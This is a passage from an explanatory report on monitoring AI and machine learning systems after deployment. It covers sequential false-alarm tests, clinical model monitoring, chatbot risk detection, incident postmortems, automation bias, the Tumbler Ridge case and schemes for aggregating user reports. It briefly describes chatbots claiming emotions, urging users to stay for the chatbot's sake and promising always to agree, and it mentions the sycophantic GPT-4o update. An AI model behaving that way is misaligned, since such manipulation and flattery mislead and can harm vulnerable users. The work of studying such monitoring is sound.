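False alarms accumulate when people check often. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating a test on a growing dataset causes the same problem more slowly. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with simulated data whose true average never changed. They used a standard formula for a lower bound on the average, set to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong about that often at any one sample size, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

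One remedy is to divide the 10% among all the checks, so that each has a much smaller chance of a false alarm. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because successive checks share most of their data and tend to give false alarms together. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however often anyone checks.

The test needs a sample of labelled cases from before deployment and a stream of labelled cases afterwards. Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 earlier cases. Allowing for chance, the tester calculates that the true error rate was at most 12.5%. Adding a tolerance of 5 percentage points gives a threshold of 17.5%, and the test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the error rate after deployment exceeds it. In the first 200 cases after deployment, the error rate is 25%, but the lower bound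 on the true rate is only 16%, so the test raises no alarm. After 400 cases, the error rate is still 25%, but the lower bound has risen to 19%, so the test raises an alarm. If the true error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of an alarm stays below the chosen limit, even if the test runs forever.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not how long it takes to detect a real change. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that smaller increases in loss take longer to detect on average. A slight deterioration may therefore affect many people before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm.

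A long record of low error can further delay detection. When the data may drift gradually, the test tracks the average error since deployment. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. Its overall average doesn't pass a 15% limit until 334 cases later, and only then can the test begin to gather evidence that the limit has been broken. Starting a new test at every time point and acting on the first alarm avoids this problem but gives a weaker guarantee. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the combined procedure guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 observations.

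These tests also can't make up for selective labels, such as a bank's missing repayment records for the applicants it rejected.

### Working with few labels

People often have to label cases by hand. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of hand labels needed by having a second model label the remaining cases and then correcting its mistakes.

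Suppose the second model marks 12% of 1,000 unchecked answers as wrong. People check 100 other answers and find 15% wrong, while the second model marks 10% of the same 100 as wrong. The model underestimates the error rate on the checked answers by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unchecked answers is 12 + 5 = 17%. The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the second model is poor, because the human labels correct the model's errors on average. A better second model makes the estimate less noisy and the alarm faster.

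Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions with known answers. At each step the monitor received one answer with a human label and 15 without. The questions became harder from step 200, and by step 280 the average error had passed the limit. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, roughly 220 steps and 3,500 answers later. The original method, which used only the labelled answers, raised one at about step 530. The default allowance for false alarms was a generous 25%, and a stricter one would have delayed the alarms further.

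A third method, which uses no true labels, never raised an alarm in an image test where the error passed the limit at step 600. The other two raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800.

### Monitoring a hospital readmission model

The methods so far treat the outcome as a fair test of the prediction, but in a hospital, clinicians act on the prediction before the outcome occurs, which can change that outcome. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, using a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician sees the predicted risk and either schedules a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one.

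Suppose the model flags 100 patients as likely to return if they get no follow-up. Without follow-up, 40 of the 50 frail patients and 20 of the 50 sturdier ones would return, so the flag is right 60% of the time. Clinicians give appointments to 40 of the frail patients and 10 of the sturdier ones. Among the 50 left without an appointment, 8 of the 10 frail patients and 16 of the 40 sturdier ones return. That makes 24 out of 50, so the flag now appears to be right only 48% of the time, although the model has not changed.

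The hospital can correct for this by weighting, much as a police force can correct for where it sent its officers. One in five frail patients went without an appointment, so each of those patients counts five times. Each sturdier patient without an appointment counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of returns is 40 + 20 = 60 out of 100, which is correct. But if clinicians had given every frail patient an appointment, there would be no frail patients without one to weight. Feng and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate.

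They compared three criteria for deciding that the model had deteriorated:

1. The average share of correct predictions, measured separately for patients predicted to return and not to return, falls below a threshold.
2. That share falls below a threshold within a particular subgroup of patients.
3. The predicted risks for some subgroup are more extreme than the true risks, beyond a set tolerance.

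Each criterion could use either observational data, where clinicians choose freely, or interventional data, where a random draw with known probabilities decides who gets a follow-up. This gave six procedures, each with its own version of the CUSUM chart. The researchers added a seventh, naive procedure that monitored the first criterion without correcting for the clinicians' choices.

The third criterion doesn't need weights. If the model predicts an 80% risk for frail patients and 40% for sturdier ones, its predictions for the 10 frail and 40 sturdier patients without appointments add up to 8 + 16 = 24 returns, which matches the number observed. The comparison works however many of each group the clinicians chose, provided the records include everything that affected both their choice and the patient's risk. It would fail if they chose patients who looked ill in a way nobody recorded.

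In the simulations, patients arrived one at a time, and after the 500th, the true risk of readmission rose by 10% or 20%. The rise affected either patients who had follow-up or those who didn't. Within that group, it applied to everyone, to a subgroup that the monitor already tracked, or to one that it didn't, for a total of twelve settings. The researchers set each chart's limit to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

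The third criterion detected the change most reliably among the six procedures, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Which of the first two did better depended on how many patients were affected and whether they belonged to a tracked subgroup. Random assignment helped when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed detection when the change affected patients without it, because clinicians discharged more patients without follow-up when they made the choice themselves, which produced more data about those patients.

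The naive procedure was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the clinicians' choices had pushed its readings towards an alarm before anything went wrong. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Feng and colleagues suggest that monitoring the third criterion with observational data is a reasonable choice, since it requires neither random assignment nor a preliminary study of how clinicians respond. But an alarm may mean only that the model was always poor for some small group. Every setting in the comparison also contained a real deterioration, so it shows how quickly the procedures detect a problem but not how they behave when there is none. Monitoring is further complicated in real hospitals, where, for example, staff may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model had rated that patient high-risk, which would make the prediction look correct.

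### Conversations without a correct answer

A hospital can at least count readmissions, but when someone asks a chatbot for comfort after a breakup, there is no correct answer to compare with the reply, and any harm may take months to develop. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring what the chatbot writes, which the company can see.

The Microsoft team chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human life history, a body or emotions. In the others, it asks the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises always to agree with the user, or helps to invade someone's privacy.

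Labelled real examples are scarce, so the researchers used software to write prompts that might provoke each behaviour, and collected 47,062 replies from several language models. Another language model then judged the replies for each behaviour. It made each judgement three times, and the majority vote set the label. Only 2.7% of the resulting 373,873 labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

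The best detector works in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute scans every reply and passes the suspicious ones to a language-model judge, which confirms or rejects them. On replies with human labels, an average of 86% of the detector's flags were correct (precision), and it found an average of 76% of the cases (recall). It did worst on claims of emotion.

The researchers also ran the detector on existing collections of conversations. In one collection, from people whose chats showed signs of delusion, it flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies. A flag in this collection was roughly four to seven times as likely as usual just after another of the same kind, depending on the behaviour. In WildChat, a broad sample of chats with older OpenAI models, the detector flagged 1.5% of about 10,000 replies, compared with 0.4% for the judge working alone. The detector's higher rate is hard to explain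 if it flags only replies that the judge confirms. On messages from the companion app Replika, the judge alone flagged many replies for claiming to have a body, but these were often stage directions in role-play.

Akpinar and colleagues say that a flag is a sign of risk, not evidence of harm. The detector analyzes only the chatbot's words, so it can't distinguish a user who may be amused by "I miss you" from one whose isolation the message may deepen. Leaving out users' messages also protects their privacy to some extent. To find out which patterns lead to harm, researchers would have to follow users over time and assess their wellbeing separately, which this study did not do. Without that research, a company can use the detector to learn, for example, that a new version of its chatbot claims to have feelings twice as often as the old one, but not how many people the new version has hurt.

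### When harm is rare

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common the behaviour is, so precision measured on a test set with many examples of the behaviour can be much higher than precision on ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's million conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so less than 1% of its flags would be correct.

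| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a person needs five minutes to read each flagged conversation, reading them all takes 841 hours, or about nine hours for each harmful conversation found. If the million conversations represent a single day, the company needs 105 full-time readers. A reader who has just dismissed 100 false alarms may well dismiss the next conversation even if it is harmful.

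The detector is still useful, since someone who read 10,094 conversations at random would find only one harmful case on average. But the number of flags is almost useless as a measure of harm. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, the number of flags would rise from 10,094 to 10,188. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 by chance from one million conversations to the next, so a doubling of harm would look like noise on a chart of daily flags. A slight change in how people write could easily affect the number of flags more.

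A second detector can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it checks the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the harmful ones, and wrongly keeps 2% of the others. About 86 true alarms and 200 false ones remain, which one person can read in three days. But the two stages together miss 14 or 15 harmful conversations instead of five. The calculation also assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, which would be wrong if both misclassified role-play as sincere claims.

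### What organisations monitor

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring live systems, of which 37 were academic publications and 57 were "gray" literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. The sources most often covered operational performance (such as speed, cost and failures), shifts in inputs, safety, and shifts in predictions. A monitor can measure all of these except safety without knowing whether any prediction was right.

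Only two sources monitored concept drift directly. Many more tracked predictive performance, which would reveal concept drift once outcomes arrived. But 15 sources reported problems with outcomes that arrived late, never arrived, or changed because someone had acted on the prediction. Fairness and effects on users and the business received less attention than the technical measures.

The review divides a live system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application where people use the results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. This makes it hard to trace a fault from one layer to another, and the problem that sources reported most often was finding the root cause. The review counts only publications, so it leaves out, for example, a bank that checks its default rate every month without publishing anything about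 it.

There is also little evidence that the monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluated monitoring in live use. The evidence was weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources were tool websites. Most evaluations measured technical qualities such as accuracy and speed, and few measured effects on people or the business.

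## How do developers and deployers watch their systems, and what do they miss?

Several people usually have to act between an alarm and a repair. Suppose a company sells clinics a language model that drafts replies to patients, and it releases a version that sometimes leaves out warnings about doses. The company's software logs each request and reply, along with the time and the model version. A detector flags some of the replies, or someone complains about them, and a person on duty decides whether they show a fault and how serious it is. Someone with the authority to stop the release does so. Engineers look for the cause and repair it, and then somebody tests the repaired version on the kind of request that led to the faulty replies.

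Any of these steps can fail. If the log leaves out the version number, nobody can connect the bad replies with Monday's release. If the person on duty can't stop the system, clinics keep sending faulty replies while that person looks for someone who can. The engineer who wrote the fix may be too quick to believe it worked.

### Staged release, rollback and responsibility

Companies limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it in stages. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first, and engineers compare their results with everyone else's. Suppose 1% of a million daily requests go to the new version, and it fails on 2% of them where the old one failed on 1%. The engineers will see about 200 failures where they expected 100, and can stop the release after a day. But if the new version does serious harm once in 100,000 replies, there is a 90% chance that no case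 will occur in the canary group on the first day.

If the fault appears later, the company can roll back to the previous version, but only if engineers have kept that version working. Rolling back doesn't undo what has already happened. Patients who received letters without dose warnings still have those letters, so the clinic needs a record of who received which letter.

Some problems are visible only across several replies. In an April 2026 post quoted in Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*, OpenAI wrote that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. Companies therefore also analyse usage. For example, software groups conversations by topic or account and counts the worrying ones. A person then reads a sample or the most serious cases.

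*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether anybody has each of these jobs. It provides a matrix of what each group, from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, is responsible for at each stage of the system's life. An outside assessor interviews the people involved and compares their practice with a list of good practices. The researchers tried this on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method finds real problems, but they didn't test whether organisations that use it go on to do less harm.

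Staff who check their own employer have a conflict of interest, but outside assessors often can't get the data they need. OpenAI is trying to avoid both problems with an arrangement it announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from a secure environment on its premises.

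### What providers and deployers can each see

In the example, the company that built the model is the provider, and the clinic that uses it is the deployer. Each has evidence the other lacks.

| Event | What the provider can see | What the clinic can see |
|---|---|---|
| A new version leaves out dose warnings | The date of the change, and similar faults at other clinics | Replies that got worse for no apparent reason |
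| A patient takes the wrong dose | Usually nothing | The patient's record, or a phone call |
| Staff stop reading drafts before sending them | Perhaps fewer edits, if the software logs them | Staff habits, if a manager looks |
| The clinic starts treating more children | A change in the requests, if it may read them | The change itself and the reason for it |

A provider that releases a model's weights for anyone to download sees even less. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that other people can use and modify such a model without its developer's oversight. All monitoring is then left to whoever runs the model.

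Deployers don't always check how well their systems work. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. A hospital that doesn't check accuracy on its own data relies on results from other places, where patients may be older or doctors may record symptoms differently. The figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean one check before launch or a review every month.

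### Three faults in Claude that users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's assistant, Claude, gave some users worse answers because of three faults in the software that runs the model, not in its training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent some requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model | Fix released on 4 September and complete on all platforms by 18 September |
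| Engineers misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| A code change exposed an error in the compiler for the same chips | 25 August | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word | Rollback on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, which an ordinary benchmark would probably miss. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and every misdirected request gets a wrong answer. The average score would fall by 0.64 points, but chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points between sets of 1,000 questions. Anthropic explains that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the actual effect on scores would have been even smaller.

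The fault affected some users much more than average. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, that user's follow-up requests tended to go there too, so one person could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server during this period.

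The third fault came from a repair. To pick each word, Claude's software ranks the candidates by probability and draws at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that it sometimes dropped the top candidate because different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results. The error was intermittent and depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

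Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints until late in the month, when it opened an investigation. It had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, and it admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The reports also contradicted each other because there were three faults on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the team didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers.

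Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they heard about. The company plans to build tools that help engineers investigate complaints without weakening users' privacy, and to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. Such tests could have caught the routing fault, which even a perfect test on a correctly configured server would have missed.

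Checking the repairs also took time. On 12 September Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed a fix for each cause and was monitoring the results. A tiny share of requests on Google's cloud platform still went to the wrong servers until 16 September. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. This is the company's own account, though it had little to gain by falsely reporting that its customers noticed the problem first.

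### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Many organisations rely on a person to review a system's recommendations. These reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays, with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong, probably a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept. A more accurate tool would make fewer errors, but it would also give reviewers more reason to stop checking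 its suggestions.

Training may not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of them saw language model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small and used written cases, and a doctor with a real patient might be more careful or more rushed.

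In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022), a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee algorithms in government. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argues that people generally can't do the job these policies give them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human in charge, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could go ahead.

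Green's argument is strong against policies that simply assume oversight works, but weaker as a reason to remove reviewers, since even the least experienced radiologists rejected some of the bad suggestions. An agency's review before adoption also can't stop a particular wrong decision two years later. Both kinds of review seem necessary, and an organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose it mixes 100 cases with known errors into their work, and they catch 60. If they also caught 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, and they missed about 20. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

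### The Tumbler Ridge account

A reviewer may also recognise a danger but have no power to act on it. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that this happened before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI or the police have confirmed the main events in the Tumbler Ridge case. In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". According to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for referral, and banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and half-brother at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the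 shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban by opening a second account. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this account only after the police published her name. When OpenAI closed her first account, it lost its best way to monitor a user it already considered dangerous.

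What happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 is in dispute. Shannon Bond's NPR story *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes complaints by people affected by the shooting. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, and that the company's global affairs team, whose work includes public relations, overruled them. OpenAI denies the claims. British Columbia filed its own suit in September 2026, and its attorney general says that OpenAI refused to show provincial officials the conversations, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Without the conversations, outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

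By OpenAI's account, the detector worked and the company considered the right question, so the outcome depended on its threshold for reporting. OpenAI has said that it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, but a rule that requires such evidence will exclude a person who is still months away from acting. The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. According to the article, the company says that it would have reported the account under guidelines it has adopted since June 2025, and that it has improved its detection of people who return after a ban.

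British Columbia asserts in its complaint that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, because it depends on what the police would have found and done eight months earlier.

A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Most people who write to a chatbot about violence will never attack anyone, so most referrals would be false alarms. Some of these users are writing fiction and others are looking for help. A police visit could frighten or endanger a person in crisis, and people who expect one may stop confiding in anyone. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If that is true, the number of cases would be a reason to hire more reviewers and set clearer criteria, and perhaps also not to refer every case.

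OpenAI also cited the user's privacy. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province replies that the company already had her name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The policy left that decision to OpenAI. Anthropic's privacy rules had kept engineers from seeing the evidence they needed, whereas at OpenAI the evidence had already triggered an alert and the company had to decide whether to pass it on.

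Companies also have commercial reasons not to act on a warning. A delayed launch loses sales, reviewers cost money, and a report to the police can become a news story about the product. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. Acting on a false warning also harms users, who lose a product that works. But the team responsible for sales or publicity will notice the effects of a delay immediately, and may never meet the people it would have protected.

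### Reward Reports

After an incident, investigators need to know what the designers wanted the system to do, what they expected to go wrong, and why they changed it. Reward Reports, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed for systems that change after release, are meant to hold this information. They have six parts, which could look like this for the heating controller whose house had mould in the back bedroom:

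| Part | Entry for the heating controller |
|---|---|
| System details | The maker's name and contact details, and the dates when this reward is in use |
| Optimization intent | A warm hall at seven for little gas. Humidity is an oversight metric, which the maker watches but doesn't reward |
| Institutional interface | The owner and the lodger, and how either can object |
| Implementation | One sensor in the hall, and a new start time after each morning's result |
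| Evaluation | Tests in a simulated house, and reasons why real houses may differ |
| System maintenance | A review every autumn, or sooner if humidity passes 70% or anyone reports damp |

The last part also contains a changelog. Its first entry might record that in March the lodger reported mould, and that the maker added a penalty for humidity in the bedroom and expected gas use to rise by a tenth. If gas use then rises by half, the next reviewer knows that the maker misunderstood something. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other machine learning documentation, which usually describes a model at one moment. They also suggest that a defined group of affected people could have the power to demand an audit, so that a review wouldn't depend on the maker's own measurements.

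Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 to learn from its users' feedback. They corresponded with its designers and listed questions that the existing documents didn't answer, including how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. The same questions would have been useful at OpenAI before the GPT-4o update.

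There is little sign that developers have adopted the idea. Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and invited others to contribute to a public collection. But these are demonstrations, and the proposal gives no example of a company that kept such a report through a series of updates and caught a fault because of it. Even simpler documents have spread slowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes uneven use of model cards, which are short summaries of a model's purpose and limits, and notes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

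The work involved may be one reason. A company like Cursor, which can update its coding agent every five hours, would have to write several changelog entries a day or have software write them, with no guarantee that anyone would read them. Companies may also not want competitors to learn what they reward, or plaintiffs to learn which failures they foresaw. A private report would avoid both problems and still help the company's own engineers. For example, a dated list of changes beside a chart of complaints might have helped someone at Anthropic find the server change of 29 August sooner.

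## What do users, affected people and outside investigators add?

In the clinic example, a patient who receives a letter without a dose warning may not know that a language model drafted it. If she takes too much of the medicine and goes to hospital a week later, she and the hospital doctor have evidence that isn't in the company's logs, because the interaction ended when the clinic sent the letter. Outsiders also include people who never used the system, such as the pensioners who received the fraudster's letter. Outsiders can also compare companies. If six employers each reject an applicant within minutes, the applicant may suspect that they all use the same screening software, while each employer sees only its own applicants.

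But the patient doesn't know which version of the model wrote her letter, or whether other patients got one like it. A job applicant can learn almost nothing from a single rejection, since employers turn down most people who apply. Somebody has to collect many such experiences before anyone can distinguish a pattern from bad luck.

### From single complaints to a pattern

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose reporting schemes that each cover one AI system and let the people it affects report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive to learn how the system behaves, rather than to settle each complaint, and must act when certain patterns appear. The paper gives four examples, of which only the first is an established scheme.

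| System | Who reports | What they send | Pattern that calls for action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in the United States | Patients, doctors and manufacturers | The vaccine, the side effect, and the patient's age and sex | A side effect turns up unusually often | More research and a public notice |
| A hospital's AI scribe, which writes up appointments | Health workers | Comments, the scribe's text and their edits | Repeated errors of one type, such as medicines taken on a schedule | Feedback to the maker and guidance for staff |
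| A bank's lending algorithm (hypothetical) | Loan applicants | Demographic details and a claim of discrimination | One group suffers more than others | Evidence for a lawsuit |
| ChatGPT (speculative) | Users | A transcript and a comment | A new model is dangerously sycophantic | A return to the old model and a review of the tests |

A company that runs its own scheme knows when it released each version and can repair a fault itself, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A charity or government agency can bring in the press or the courts, though it knows little beyond what people send it. A hospital that buys a scribe can't change the product, but it can change how its staff use it and complain to the maker as a customer.

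Many complaint systems do not combine reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in the same data. By contrast, staff at the national vaccine database look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

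Social media sometimes does this job informally, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Likes and reposts showed OpenAI that many users had the same complaint. But people repost what is funny or shocking, so reports of a dull fault that affects a small group may never spread. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme like the one they propose that is in mainstream use for AI.

### Testing whether one group reports too often

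A reporting scheme needs a rule for deciding when reports form a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used or encountered the system. It raises an alarm when the first share is more than β times the second, where β is a chosen factor.

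Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but files 35 of the first 100 reports. One version of the test works like a gambler betting that the group is over-represented. The gambler starts with £1, which is multiplied by 1.4 for each report from the group and by 0.9 for each report from anyone else. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the bets are fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, and the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10. The test therefore raises an alarm at £10, which keeps the risk of a false alarm to 10%. After 35 reports from the group and 65 from others, the gambler has about £138, so the test has raised an alarm. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes. If the administrator watches 29 groups at once, the limit rises to £290 to keep the total risk at 10%, and this group would need a few more reports to reach it.

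The alarm shows that the group files more reports than expected, but this may not be because it suffers more harm. Suppose its members are twice as likely as other users to report a harm. Then a group with 20% of the users and an ordinary rate of harm would file 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) of the reports, or about 33%. If the bets are set to be fair at that share, the gambler's £1 shrinks to about 17p and there is no alarm.

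| How readily the group reports, compared with others | Reports expected if harm is equal | Harm implied by 35 reports, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Half as readily | 11 | 4.3 times |
| Equally | 20 | 2.2 times |
| Twice as readily | 33 | 1.1 times |
| Three times as readily | 43 | 0.7 times |

The same 35 reports could come from a group that the system harms four times as often as others or from one that it harms less. To handle this, Dai and colleagues assume that a group's number of reports per case of harm is at most *b* times the average for the whole population. If the test shows that a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, the group's rate of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With *b* = 1.25 and β = 1.75, that is at least 1.4 times the average. Investigators can't determine *b* from the reports alone, just as a bank can't determine from its records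 how risky its rejected applicants were.

A low number of reports from a group is also poor evidence that the group is safe. Its members may seldom report because they don't trust the administrator or don't speak the language of the form, and the group may then never set off the alarm even if the system treats it worst.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage applications

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. They set β to 2, which assumes that no group filed mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports.

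The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. A quicker but approximate test flagged them on 22 February, after 34 reports. With β raised to 3, the betting test flagged them on 5 April, after 80 reports. Boys aged 12 to 17 were flagged in May, around the time the vaccine became available to most of them. Researchers who analysed the reports at the time did not confirm the pattern in young men until later studies, so a running test might have saved some time.

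That comparison slightly favours the test, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 doctors first had to notice a handful of cases. The researchers also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine, by multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were young by the share who were men.

The second trial used real loan data but simulated reports. In 2021 journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019 data, even among applicants whose debts were low for their income. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 applicants from the same data, divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated who would report a rejection. They counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant's debts were low for their income. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the betting test.

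| Who tends to report | Reports before the first alarm (β = 1.2) | Harm in the flagged group, compared with average | Reports before the first alarm (β = 1.8) | Harm in the flagged group, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with low debts | 638 | 1.70 times | 16,425 | 1.98 times |
| Everyone who was rejected | 519 | 1.65 times | 9,977 | 1.89 times |
| Mostly people with high debts | 403 | 1.65 times | 4,629 | 1.76 times |

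The test usually found a group that really had more of these rejections, even when most reports came from people whom the lender may have had good reason to refuse. It needed many more reports when β was higher. In one of the 100 runs behind the 16,425 figure, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. The approximate test was faster but less reliable. In one setting, where β was 1.6 and most reports came from people with high debts, the first group it flagged had on average only 1.05 times the usual rate of harm.

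The definition of harm is also weak because it counts the share of all a group's applicants who had low debts and were still rejected. A group with a larger share of low-debt applicants can therefore appear more harmed even if the bank treats everyone alike. Suppose a bank rejects 10% of low-debt applicants from every group. If 80% of one group have low debts, compared with 50% of applicants overall, 8% of that group are harmed, compared with 5% overall. The test would flag the group as suffering 1.6 times the average harm. An alarm is thus a reason to examine the bank's decisions, but it would be weak evidence in court.

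### What drug and aviation reporting have that AI reporting lacks

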